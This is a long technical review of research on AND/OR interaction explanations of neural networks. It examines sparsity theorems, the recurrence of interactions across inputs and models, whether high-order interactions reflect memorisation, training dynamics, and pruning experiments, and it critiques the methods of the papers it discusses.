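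Periodic functions are another exception. If the score is the sine of the sum of the unmasked values, it can rise and fall repeatedly as more variables are unmasked, which breaks monotonicity.

Parity rules also break monotonicity. The researchers trained a small network to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. It classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, but p was between 9.9 and 19.7. Even at the lower end, n^p is about 8 billion for ten variables, so a bound based on it doesn't restrict the number of interactions.

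The paper argues that parity isn't typical of classification tasks because it has "no inference patterns". Parity is certainly unlike recognising a dog, but a person can state its rule in one sentence, and the network fitted its training data perfectly. The rule just has no short description in terms of ANDs.

### The 2026 version

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a new version of the theory that covers AND and OR interactions together. It drops the order limit, which is a real improvement, and replaces the three assumptions with two criteria. After rescaling the scores so that the fully masked input scores 0 and the full input scores below 1, the average score must rise with every additional unmasked variable. It must also rise smoothly:

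|ū(k+2) − 2ū(k+1) + ū(k)| ≤ C/n

The left-hand side is the change in average gain from one added variable to the next, and C is a constant. If every variable adds the same amount, the change is zero. For the nine-variable OR, the first variable adds 0.9 on average and the second adds 0.1. The change is 0.8, so with ten variables C would have to be at least 8. If OR terms are allowed, that rule can be represented with one effect instead of 511.

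The bound on the number of salient interactions is now

U = B / (η · ε)

B is the smallest sum of absolute order totals, counting ANDs and ORs separately, that reproduces the average scores to within a tolerance ε, which is also the threshold for salience. The cancellation share η is now a single number for all orders combined.

Zhang and colleagues say that they measured η rather than deriving it. In language models it was above 0.1 for over 96.6% of inputs, with a mean of 0.376. In image networks it was above 0.1 for over 86.9%, with a mean of 0.247. On average, opposing effects cancelled about 62% of the total strength in language models and 75% in image networks. For up to 13% of the image inputs, cancellation makes the bound at least ten times as large as B/ε. The fitting procedure probably raises η, because it minimises the sum of absolute effects, which is the denominator of η.

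They estimated B by simulation. For each combination of n, C and ε, they generated 10,000 sequences of average scores that met both criteria, calculated B for each, and reported the 95th percentile. This percentile was at most 7.8 in some settings and at most 108.5 in others. It describes most of the simulated sequences, but 5% have a higher B, and the average scores of real networks may be distributed quite differently.

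The bound on the number of interactions is B divided by both η and ε, so it is much larger than B itself. With the language models' mean share η of 0.376 and an ε of 0.02, which matches the 2% tolerance in the researchers' fits, a B of 7.8 gives a bound of about 1,040, and a B of 108.5 gives about 14,400. Ten variables have 2,048 candidate effects and twenty have about two million, so the same bound can be weak for a short input and strong for a long one. At a share of 0.1, even a B of 7.8 gives a bound of 3,900, which places no restriction on an input of ten variables.

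The bound also can't be as low as the counts the same study measured, which averaged between 10.2 and 79.1. The effects must add up to within ε of the full input's score, so if that score is close to 1, B is at least about 0.98, and U is at least 130 at the mean share. The theory can help explain why the number of interactions isn't enormous, but the finding that there are only a few dozen comes from measurement.

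Zhang and colleagues report that most inputs meet both criteria. For image networks, they checked this by merging the 25 blocks of each picture into 13 units and running the networks on all 8,192 masked versions. They used only ten of the blocks to count salient interactions, so the counts and the check of the criteria come from different tables of scores.

### Can a network be sparse without having learned concepts?

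Both papers attribute sparsity to the task rather than the architecture. Ren and colleagues say that a well-trained network usually has sparse interactions when its task requires it to handle partly masked inputs smoothly. If they are right, sparse interactions are evidence that the network's score falls gradually as more of the input is masked.

Sparsity alone can't show that a network has learned concepts, because a function can be sparse without having learned anything. For example, we could roll a die for each of ten words and define the score as the sum of the numbers for the words that remain. The average score rises steadily with the number of words remaining, p is 1, and there are only ten effects. This function meets all the assumptions of the 2023 theorem with M = 1, but it contains no information about language. Conversely, the parity network learned its training task but isn't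 sparse.

Ren and colleagues similarly limit their claim. They set aside what they call cognitive issues and ask only whether a small set of patterns can reproduce the scores. In the abstract, they explain "symbolic concepts" as "sparse primitive inference patterns", and they conclude that it is still hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network.

They also argue from sparsity that the same interactions must recur across inputs, because otherwise the total number of patterns in the network would become explosively large. But the theorem only limits the number of interactions for each input. If a thousand passages each had 29 interactions that no other passage shared, there would be 29,000 interactions in total, and the assumptions allow this. Chen and colleagues, from the same group, cite the sparsity theorems but say it is "still hard" to regard interactions as faithful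 primitive patterns when they fail to generalise.

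## Do the same interactions recur across inputs and networks?

The theory of sparsity does not establish whether interactions recur from one input to the next. If they didn't, an interaction would do little more than summarise one table of scores. Li and Zhang argued that a real unit of knowledge should appear in many inputs of the same kind, push the score in the same direction each time, and appear in other networks trained for the same task. They devised a measure for each.

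Interactions can be compared across inputs only if the inputs' variables correspond, as the nose and left cheek do across faces but the third and seventh words of different sentences do not. Li and Zhang therefore measured recurrence across inputs on tables, where every input has the same columns, and on images and point clouds whose parts people had marked. Studies of language models instead keep the words fixed and change either the network or the text around them.

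### How much of each list a dictionary covers

Li and Zhang listed the salient interactions of every input in one category and put the k most frequent ones in a dictionary. They then calculated its coverage:

ρ(k) = average over inputs x of |D(k) ∩ Ω(x)| / |Ω(x)|

Here Ω(x) is the set of salient interactions for input x, D(k) is the dictionary, and the numerator is the number of interactions in both. If a face has 40 salient interactions and the dictionary contains 30 of them, the coverage for that face is 0.75.

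Li and Zhang found that a dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones when they set the salience threshold at 10% of the strongest effect in the input. At their usual threshold of 5%, the same coverage required 40 to 150 interactions.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with dictionaries of 100 interactions. Coverage was 83.0% for a ResNet-50 on 50 faces with glasses from the CelebA dataset, and 68.7% for PointNet on 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet. Each input had nine parts, which gives 511 non-empty sets, or 1,022 possible effects if ANDs and ORs count separately. Each dictionary therefore held about a tenth of them.

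Chance coverage would be higher than a tenth, because the dictionary contains the most frequent interactions. If each of the 50 faces had 40 salient interactions drawn at random from the 1,022, the 100 most frequent would cover nearly a quarter of the average list. The measured coverage of 83.0% is far higher, so the lists for different faces clearly resemble one another.

Some of this resemblance could come from the size of the sets alone. There are nine single parts and 36 pairs, so their AND and OR effects would fill 90 of the dictionary's 100 places without using any face images. If four-fifths of the salient interactions involved only one or two parts, this dictionary would cover four-fifths of them. It would be useful to compare its actual coverage with the 83.0%.

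A dictionary of 100 interactions is also longer than most of the lists it covers. At 83% coverage, a face with 40 salient interactions has about 33 of them in the dictionary, and the other 67 entries are not salient for that face. The dictionary narrows down the candidates, but it can't be used to predict which of them will be salient for a new face.

### Whether the effect keeps its direction

An interaction could be salient in every motorbike and still raise the score for half of them and lower it for the rest. Li and Zhang measured the consistency of its sign as

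β(S) = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻)

where m⁺ is the number of inputs in which S is salient and positive, and m⁻ is the number in which it is salient and negative. The minimum is 0.5, for an even split, and the maximum is 1. The average over all interactions, with more weight for frequent ones, was usually above 0.8.

β counts whichever sign is more common, so it would average more than 0.5 even if a coin toss decided each sign. The average would be 0.75 for an interaction salient in two inputs, 0.62 for ten inputs and 0.56 for fifty. An average above 0.8 is well above chance for interactions that occur often, which also have the most weight.

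Li and Zhang call this measure "discrimination power", but they calculated it within a single category. A wheel and a frame that consistently raised the motorbike score for motorbikes might also raise it for bicycles. The measure shows that an effect is consistent within a category, but testing whether it distinguishes that category from another would require inputs from both.

### Overlap between two networks

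To compare two networks on the same input, Li and Zhang calculated the share of the first network's salient interactions that were also salient in the second:

γ = |Ω₁ ∩ Ω₂| / |Ω₁|

Some pairs had the same architecture but different random starting parameters, and others had different architectures. The threshold for the second network stayed at 5% of its strongest effect, while the threshold for the first rose from 5% to 30%. Overlap rose with it, from about 0.5 to 0.95. These are the figures for two pairs of networks trained to recognise handwritten threes:

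| First network's threshold | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two VGG-13 networks | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Two VGG-16 networks | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With equal thresholds, 44% of the salient interactions in one VGG-16 network were not salient in the other, although both networks had the same architecture and task. The figures on the right show much more overlap, but they cover only the strongest interactions and are based on a lenient test. An interaction at 30% of the maximum strength in one network counts as shared if it reaches 5% in the other, even if its sign is different.

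As a control, Li and Zhang drew random lists with the same numbers of sets, and these usually overlapped by less than 0.05. The overlap of two random lists is, on average, the second list's share of all possible sets, so it is low mostly because the lists are short.

The control matched the number of interactions but not their order, meaning the number of parts in each. Of the 511 sets that nine parts can form, 420 have between three and six members, so random lists consist mostly of medium-sized sets. If two networks each had 30 salient interactions chosen at random from the 45 single parts and pairs, their average overlap would be 30/45, or 0.67. Two lists of 30 drawn from all 511 sets would overlap by 0.06 on average. Networks that shared only a preference for small sets could therefore overlap far more than the control. A fair comparison would draw random sets of the same orders as the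 real ones.

### Three cases where recurrence or interactions disappeared

Li and Zhang also looked for conditions under which networks would not learn recurring interactions.

**Wrong labels.** They gave random labels to a growing share of the training examples in the dataset for locating a device indoors from wifi signals. A small network trained on each version had to memorise the wrong labels one by one. As the share of random labels grew, dictionaries covered fewer of the salient interactions and the signs became less consistent.

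**Noisy inputs.** Using the same dataset and type of network, they replaced each input x with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is random noise and δ runs from 0 to 1. Coverage and sign consistency again fell as δ increased.

In one experiment, image networks were trained to tell pictures of birds from pieces of background. In a modified version, every bird was blue and every background red, so colour alone distinguished them. Networks trained on the modified pictures reached 100% accuracy, compared with about 96% on the originals. A much smaller share of their interaction strength came from sets of several patches, presumably because one blue patch is enough to recognise a blue bird.

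The cases with noise are good evidence that the formula doesn't guarantee recurrence. The effects add up to the score in all of these networks, however bad the labels, but the same interactions recur only if the training data contains regular patterns to learn. Both experiments used one small dataset and one architecture, so they don't show how much noise would stop interactions from recurring in a larger network.

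The shortcut case is different, because nothing in it suggests that the network's behaviour varied from one bird to the next. "Blue means bird" is a consistent rule that requires few combinations of input variables.

### Shared interactions in language models

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues, again including Zhang, compared pairs of language models. They drew the pairs from 16 open models, ranging from BERT and RoBERTa to recent versions of Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and Phi, with up to 14 billion parameters. The inputs were the beginnings of 20 sentences from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, with ten words of each as variables. For each pair of models, they picked a next word that both ranked highly and analysed its log odds. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign in each.

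The models had between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 unshared ones. These ranges suggest lists of about 80, in which case only 3% to 28% were shared. That is far below the overlap Li and Zhang found in small networks, although the rule about signs makes this test stricter. Lou and colleagues give no figure for random lists. Two lists of 80 drawn at random from 2,046 AND and OR effects would have about three in common, with one or two agreeing in sign. The lowest counts are therefore close to chance, but the highest are well above it.

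The paper's main result concerns the share of the score, which makes the agreement look much greater. The researchers added up the shared effects and the unshared effects separately and calculated

κ = average over prompts of |shared total| / (|shared total| + |unshared total|)

κ was between 61% and 77% for the more advanced models and lower for older models such as BERT and Falcon-7B. A caption in the paper describes the more advanced models' values as more than two-thirds, but the lowest are below that.

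Positive and negative effects cancel before κ is calculated. Suppose the shared effects add up to 3, while the unshared ones are +10 and −9. Then κ is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, although the unshared effects have a combined strength of 19. Lou and colleagues found strong cancellation among the unshared interactions and compare them to noise. But effects that cancel when every word is present may not cancel when some are masked, so the unshared interactions can still be essential for matching the model's scores on masked inputs.

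Choosing a next word that both models favour also makes agreement more likely, since at least some words in the prompt must raise its score in both. Zhang and colleagues report that two further pairs of models share a high proportion of their interaction effects: Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek version of Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek version of Qwen. Agreement was greatest for effects involving one or two words.

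### Changing the wording of a prompt

A less demanding test keeps the same network and changes only an unimportant detail of the input. Qin and colleagues at Tongji University did this with 50 open language models, using multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks, ARC and MMLU. Their corresponding author, Wen Shen, also worked on the 2023 proof of sparsity. The input variables were the words of the question and the answer options. The researchers placed these words in five templates that differed only in details such as capitalization ("Answers" or "ANSWERS") and separators.

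For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Qin and colleagues summarised such changes by averaging, over every interaction that was salient under at least one of two templates,

|I₁ − I₂| / ((|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2)

where I₁ and I₂ are the effects under the two templates. An unchanged effect gives 0, a doubled effect gives 0.67, and any change of sign gives 2, the maximum. The averages ran from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest of these is what an effect would give if it grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5.

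When the change of template altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions changed sign, as expected by chance. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original size. The interactions were more stable when the answer remained the same, but most still changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

Several features of the measure exaggerate the instability. It gives weak interactions as much weight as strong ones, and an interaction that is barely salient under one template and near zero under the other scores almost 2. The analysis also fits ANDs and ORs separately for each prompt, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating such a fit can change the result. Repeating the fit on an unchanged prompt would show how much of the measured instability comes from the fitting rather than the model.

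Qin and colleagues attribute the changes to the models and use them to compare models. Interactions were steadier in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and in models given worked examples in the prompt. These comparisons may well be right, but if capital letters can reverse the sign of an interaction, either the model's response to those words depends on trivial details or the method can't measure it reliably. Either possibility fits poorly with the idea that an interaction represents a stable concept.

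### Extracting interactions from two networks together

Chen and colleagues responded to the instability of the usual fit by extracting interactions from two or more networks at once. For two networks, their procedure minimises

(sum over all sets of the larger of the two networks' absolute effects) + α · (sum of all absolute effects in both networks)

with α between 0 and 1. The sums include AND and OR effects. In the first term, only the larger effect counts for each set. If one network has an effect of 2 for a pair of words, the other can have any effect up to 2 for the same pair without increasing this term.

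That makes sharing cheap, and it can create a shared interaction where one of the networks has none. Take the review with "clever" and "lovely", whose words add 1.20 and 1.50 to the score and don't interact. The same scores also fit a description with an AND interaction and an OR interaction. Now add a second, invented network that raises the score by 2.00 only when both words are present:

| | "clever" alone | "lovely" alone | AND | OR |
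|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, additive description | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| First network, alternative description | 0 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Second network | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The total absolute effect in both networks is 4.70 under either description of the first network, so the second term doesn't affect the choice. The first term is 1.20 + 1.50 + 2.00 = 4.70 with the additive description and 0.30 + 2.00 + 1.20 = 3.50 with the alternative. The procedure therefore chooses the alternative, and the AND of "clever" and "lovely" appears as an interaction that both networks share.

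Chen and colleagues assume that well-trained networks divide their scores between ANDs and ORs in similar ways. They therefore split each network's adjustable γ values into a part common to the networks and a part specific to that network, and they limit the size of the specific part. This step also favours agreement between the networks.

They tested the procedure on three pairs of networks: two sizes of BERT on film reviews, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B on next-word prediction, and ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on images of handwritten threes. For all three pairs, joint extraction found more shared interactions than separate extraction. They suggest that good networks may converge on a set of "ultimate interactions" for a task. But the procedure is designed to increase overlap, so the increase is not a finding about the networks.

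Each description still has to match its own network's scores to within a small tolerance, so the results do show that two networks' scores allow descriptions with many terms in common. Running the procedure on two networks trained for unrelated tasks would show how many common terms it finds when there is little to share. Li and Zhang extracted interactions from each network separately, as did Lou and colleagues, so their studies avoid this particular problem.

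### From recurrence to concepts

Li and Zhang reasoned that a mere rearrangement of the scores would probably not carry over to another input. This is true only if the scores themselves don't carry over. If masking the same parts changes the scores of two motorbikes in similar ways, any fixed formula will give similar results for both, even one that nobody would associate with concepts. For example, the Fourier coefficients would recur, and so would any sum of the scores.

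AND effects that only correct for double counting would also recur. If a network applied the same OR rule to three columns of a table in every row, the rule's seven AND effects would always be salient and have the same signs, and a second network that learned the rule would have all seven too. All three measures would be perfect, even though four of the seven effects would only correct for overlaps between the columns.

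Recurrence is unlikely to be accidental. Small irregularities in the scores accumulate in high-order effects, so two lists of interactions agree on large sets only if the tables of scores are very similar. High coverage and consistent signs show that a network treats different inputs in a category in much the same way, at least when the analyst masks their parts.

Networks may also agree because they learned from the same data. Li and Zhang varied the starting parameters and the architecture but trained each pair for the same task on the same dataset, so any quirk of that dataset could produce the same interactions in both networks. For example, every network trained on the modified bird pictures could learn to respond to blue. Their agreement would then reflect how the researchers coloured the pictures more than anything about birds.

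Lou and colleagues argue that shared architecture or a common origin is unlikely to explain all the agreement between language models, because models from different families also agree. The remaining candidate is the training text, much of which comes from the same public web pages. Some of the models also aren't independent. One of the DeepSeek models is a LLaMA model that DeepSeek trained further, so its high agreement with LLaMA3-8B is expected. Lou and colleagues leave the cause of the agreement open.

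A better test would train the second network on different examples. Zhang and colleagues do this in their work on generalisation by training the second network on the test set, and they measure agreement separately for each order of interaction. But training and test examples usually come from the same collection, so both networks can learn the same quirks of the data. If someone had coloured all the birds blue before dividing the pictures into two sets, for example, both networks would still learn the colour.

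## Are high-order interactions learned concepts or memorised details?

Networks agree less on interactions of higher order, so it is least clear what the largest interactions represent. A rich concept such as a motorbike joins many parts, so an effect that needs the wheel, frame, handle and light together looks more like a concept than the effect of a wheel alone. But an AND of many parts applies only when all of them are present. If each part of one photograph had an independent 80% chance of appearing in another photograph of the same kind, a pair would recur 64% of the time and a set of nine only 13%. A network could use such a large set to recognise a single training photograph and almost nothing else.

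An interaction's order also differs from how difficult people find the concept. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares a small ball in an image with a large one. People find both equally easy, but the large ball has a much higher order when the variables are pixels. In most of the experiments below, an input has about ten variables, and a high-order interaction involves roughly four or more of them.

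### Checking each order against a second network

A detail that a network memorised from its own training examples should be missing from a network that never saw them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, test for this by training a second network with the same architecture on the test data and giving both networks the same input. An interaction in the first network counts as generalisable if it is also salient in the second and has the same sign. This takes much less computation than searching a whole test set for each interaction.

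In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the test to two VGG-16 networks, each trained on one half of the Tiny-ImageNet training images. Shared interactions accounted for over 70% of the summed effects of all salient interactions at order one, and 32.75% at order six. Across the orders, 42.7% of the positive effects and 31.6% of the negative effects came from shared interactions, so more than half of the total interaction strength was specific to one network.

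The overlap expected by chance also depends on order. Suppose eight of the ten single-variable effects are salient in the second network, but only 20 of the 420 possible AND and OR effects of order six. If the networks were unrelated and signs agreed half the time, they would share 40% of the first-order effects and about 2.4% of the sixth-order ones. With these hypothetical baselines, 70% is less than twice the chance level and 32.75% is nearly 14 times it. Sixth-order interactions are shared less often, but in this example those that are shared are much less likely to be coincidences.

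Interactions that fail to carry over aren't all memorised details either. Different random starting parameters can be enough to make many salient interactions differ, as Li and Zhang found with pairs of VGG-16 networks. Small irregularities in the scores also accumulate in high-order effects, which lowers agreement at those orders even between networks that learned the same rules. Training two networks on the same half of Tiny-ImageNet would give a fairer baseline for each order. If networks trained on different halves disagreed more than that, only the extra disagreement would come from the choice of images.

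Zhou and colleagues had already compared orders without a second network. For each category and order, they averaged every AND effect over the training inputs and again over the test inputs, then measured the similarity of the two lists as

similarity = (sum of the smaller values) / (sum of the larger values)

with positive and negative effects in separate entries. Suppose two pairs of variables have average effects of 2 and −1 in training and 1 and 1 in testing. The smaller values add up to 1 and the larger ones to 4, so the similarity is 0.25. Similarity was higher for low orders than for high ones in small networks trained on census records, television news data and handwritten digits.

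This result has a similar gap. If high-order effects vary more from one input to the next, their averages will differ between any two samples of inputs, including two halves of the training set. Comparing those halves would show how much of the reported difference depends on whether the network saw the inputs in training.

Zhou and colleagues offer a reason why high-order effects vary more. Suppose an effect is the product of k input values, each scaled to a normal value of 1, and each value receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The product still averages 1, but its variance is 1.25^k − 1. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.5 for one variable and about 1.7 for six, so the six-variable effect often changes sign. In trained networks, too, the variance of the effects rose roughly exponentially with order. Small input changes designed to mislead the network also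 made high-order effects change sign more often than low-order ones.

### How the orders change during training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, followed the interactions of seven networks through training. Before training, middle orders dominated. In the first phase, the middle and high orders faded until low orders made up nearly all the interaction strength. In the second phase, higher orders returned step by step. Shortly after the second phase began, the loss on the test data started to pull away from the loss on the training data, which is the usual sign of overfitting. (The loss is the measure of error that training reduces.)

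The pattern before training needs no explanation beyond arithmetic. Suppose the scores for ten variables are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ. The typical size of an AND effect of order k is 2^(k/2) · σ, and multiplying that by the number of sets gives the total strength to expect at each order:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
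| Number of sets | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| Total strength, in units of σ | 14 | 90 | 339 | 840 | 1,426 | 1,680 | 1,358 | 720 | 226 | 32 |

The total peaks at order six and is small at both ends, a shape the researchers call a spindle. An untrained network gives meaningless scores, so one would expect a spindle.

High-order interactions fade in the first phase partly because of how they are measured. Ren, Zhang and colleagues confirmed the two phases in image, text and point-cloud networks in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024). They counted an effect as salient if it reached 3% of the average difference between the scores for full and fully masked inputs, and they rescaled the strengths at each stage of training. An untrained network gives full and fully masked inputs nearly the same score. If the average difference is 0.1,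 the threshold is 0.003, and an effect of 0.01 is salient. Once training has raised the difference to 5, the threshold is 0.15 and the same effect no longer counts. The random effects could therefore disappear from the plots without getting any smaller.

A rising threshold can't explain the return of high orders in the second phase, because it would hide them. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, looked at how the strength at each order changed after overfitting began. The changes again formed a spindle across orders, whereas the strengths at the end of normal learning had declined steadily with order. They propose that generalisable interactions follow the declining shape and non-generalisable ones follow the spindle.

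Random scores also produce a spindle, so their finding suggests that late training adds something close to noise to the scores for most inputs. Cheng and colleagues interpret it the same way, and say that the network is fitting a few hard examples. If so, the high-order effects on an ordinary input aren't memories of that input. The 2026 study supports this reading. It followed a VGG-16 network for 256 passes through the training data and measured its interactions on 200 validation images. Middle- and high-order interactions still grew during overfitting. The network can't have memorised details of images it wasn't trained on, so these interactions must be side effects of fitting other images.

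A rise in order does not always mean overfitting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues say that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase because the network learns generalisable and over-fitted features together. Work by He and colleagues therefore divides training into three phases. In the first, simple interactions replace the initial noise. In the second, the order rises and the new interactions generalise less well, but the test loss still falls. In the third, few of the new interactions generalise, the gap between training and test loss widens, and the test loss may rise. Stopping training at the first increase in order would lose the improvement of the second phase.

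### A theory of why high orders come late

Ren and colleagues (2024) explain the second phase with a model of learning on a single input. (Qihan Ren, a joint first author, also led the 2023 proof of sparsity.) The argument has four steps.

The theory starts from the matching identity, which expresses the network's score on each masked version of the input as a sum of effects. Each set of variables has a trigger, which is 1 when all its variables are present and 0 otherwise, and a weight w, which is its effect.

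If learning is treated as regression, training means finding the right weights. The theory takes the fully trained network's weights as the target, whether they represent real rules or memorised details.

Parameters start at random values and become more orderly with training, so the researchers treat a network that hasn't finished training as one with noise in its scores. If the noise in each score has variance σ², the error in an effect of order k has variance 2^k · σ². Their model adds this noise to the triggers and assumes it is independent across triggers.

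**Solving for the weights.** Averaging over the noise turns the problem into minimising

average squared error + σ² · (sum over all sets T of 2^|T| · w(T)²)

The second term penalises large weights, and the penalty doubles with each added variable. Early in training σ² is large, so the penalty on high-order weights is strong. As σ² falls, the penalty weakens and these weights can grow. When σ² reaches zero, the weights equal those of the finished network.

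A small example shows the consequences. Suppose the finished network has two variables and a single AND effect of 1, so the score is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Solving the problem at several noise levels gives these weights:

| Noise σ² | Each variable alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

At high noise, the model uses single-variable effects that the finished network doesn't have, because they are a simple approximation to the pairwise effect. They grow at first, then vanish as the pairwise effect replaces them. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a small network to reproduce one AND among ten binary variables. The network learned a low-order AND directly. When the AND was high-order, it first learned low-order effects by mistake, then shifted to higher orders, and only later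 removed the low-order effects.

Zhou and colleagues take the detour as a reason why high-order interactions generalise poorly. But they trained the network on all 1,024 combinations of the ten variables, so there was no unseen data on which to test generalisation. The high-order AND was also the correct rule, even though the network learned it slowly, and the low-order effects were the mistakes.

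Ren and colleagues compared the theory with training curves from AlexNet and VGG on four image datasets, two sizes of BERT on film reviews, and the point-cloud network DGCNN. The predicted distribution of strength over the orders closely matched the measured one at different stages of training. However, they took the target weights from the finished network and chose σ² at each stage to give the best match. It's still informative that one fitted number per stage can reproduce the balance between several orders, but predicting σ² from the training procedure would be a much harder test.

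The noise assumption is also simplified, because the model gives every set of the same order the same noise. According to the paper's lemma, the noise on a trigger is the error in the effect divided by the size of the effect, so strong interactions should have steadier triggers than weak ones. The errors aren't independent in practice either, since overlapping sets share many of the same masked scores. The theory also covers the first phase only in outline, as a move from random weights to the best weights under high noise.

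The model does not distinguish training data from test data. It explains why high-order interactions would appear late if noise in the network falls during training, but this explanation would still hold if every high-order interaction in the finished network were a sound rule.

Independent work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also finds that they learn simple dependencies first. In *A Distributional Simplicity Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Transformers* (2024), Rende, Gerace and colleagues made copies of a text that preserved the dependencies between words only up to a chosen order. The error for low-order dependencies levelled off while the transformer was still learning higher-order ones. They studied statistical dependencies in text rather than the effects of masking, so their result supports the claim that simpler interactions are learned first, but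 not the link between high order and memorisation.

### Networks with fewer high-order interactions

If high-order interactions are mostly memorised details or noise, a network should be able to do without them. Some evidence comes from Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a fixed value. Each run draws new parameter values, so a useful rule has to keep working when they change slightly. Ren and colleagues cite their group's 2023 argument that such networks tend not to encode high-order interactions because these are the most sensitive to noise. They also cite a 2023 paper in which Liu and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn low-order interactions more easily. Both findings fit the theory, though the stable rules that networks favour may still be false.

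*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, published in September 2026, removes parameters in small steps from two trained image networks, ResNet-56 and VGG-19. It counts interactions of orders one to three as low-order and the rest as high-order, and measures how much of each group's original strength remains with the same sign after pruning.

| Parameters removed, ResNet-56 | Parameters removed, VGG-19 | Accuracy | Low-order strength kept | High-order strength kept |
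|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14.6% | Up to 59.8% | About 92% | 82% | 30% |
| 39.7% | 77.4% | About 10% | 10% | 1% |

The images belonged to ten categories, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%. Light pruning reduced the strength of the networks' high-order interactions by about 70% but barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply as the low-order interactions disappeared.

The researchers then pruned individual modules from 12 networks, including four language models. The networks kept about 70% of the strength of their low-order interactions and 15% of that of their high-order ones when pruning did little harm, compared with 40% and 10% when it did serious harm. The researchers also trained reference networks on unseen data to identify generalisable interactions. Harmless pruning removed about 10% of the strength of these interactions, and harmful pruning about 35%.

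These experiments are the best evidence that most high-order effects in such networks contribute little to accuracy. But they don't isolate those effects, because pruning a parameter also changes low-order ones. A small disturbance to the scores also changes high-order effects the most, and the study counts an effect as removed if it changes sign or falls below the threshold.

The study gives a second reason for regarding the lost interactions as noise. During light pruning, their positive and negative effects cancelled almost completely, leaving only about 4% of their total strength. Losing effects that add up to nearly zero barely changes the score, so the network kept its accuracy on whole images. But effects that cancel on the full input can still matter when part of it is masked, as with the unshared interactions in language models.

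### The middle-order difficulty

An earlier result seems to conflict with this account. Deng and colleagues, also from Zhang's group, reported in a paper presented at ICLR in 2022 that networks readily learn interactions of low and high order but have trouble with middle orders. The conflict comes from their use of the word "order". They always measured the interaction between two variables, and the order was the number of other variables left unmasked around the pair:

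J(i, j, m) = average over all sets S of m other variables of [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)]

In the earlier three-variable example, the interaction between variables 1 and 3 is 0 when variable 2 is masked and 1 when it is present. Deng and colleagues call these the order-zero and order-one interactions. The order-zero interaction equals the dividend of the pair, and the order-one interaction equals that dividend plus the dividend of the triple.

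High-order interactions between pairs, in this sense, include both the simplest ANDs and the most complex ones. If two words have a simple AND effect and interact with nothing else, J is the same for every m, including the highest. If the AND involves six variables, J is zero for each pair of them until at least four others are present.

The number of contexts helps explain why middle-order interactions are difficult to learn. For a pair among ten variables, there is only one way to leave either none or all of the other eight unmasked, but there are 70 ways to leave four. If a training step changed the interaction independently in each of those 70 contexts, the changes would partly cancel, and their average would be about 8.4 (√70) times smaller than a typical single change. A middle-order interaction therefore shifts substantially only when the change is consistent across many contexts.

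Zhou and colleagues found that salient AND interactions were more numerous at middle orders than at low or high ones, partly because there are more sets of middle size. They say this doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues because the two papers measure different quantities.

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks deliberately biased towards low, middle or high orders. The high-order networks brought their training loss close to zero but had the largest gap between training and test loss. The low-order ones fitted the training data less well and had the smallest gap. The paper's title suggests that it continues Deng and colleagues' work, so its orders are probably context sizes too. If so, its high-order networks are those in which pairs of variables interact strongly when most of the input is visible, and we can infer little about large ANDs from their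 overfitting.

### Parity and grokking as tests

To separate high order from memorisation, one needs a task whose true rule is of high order. Parity over a few of many variables, known as sparse parity, is such a task. Suppose an input has ten binary digits, all equal to 1, and the correct score is 1 if an odd number of the first six are present and 0 if an even number are. The other four digits don't matter. A network that learned this rule would give the right answer for every masked version, seen or unseen, and would have these AND effects:

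| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of effects | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Each effect | 1 | −2 | 4 | −8 | 16 | −32 |
| Total | 6 | −30 | 80 | −120 | 96 | −32 |

Interactions of orders four to six make up 68% of the total strength. If two networks trained on different examples had both learned the rule, they would share all these effects. The test with a second network would therefore correctly classify the effects as generalisable, whereas judging by order alone would misclassify them.

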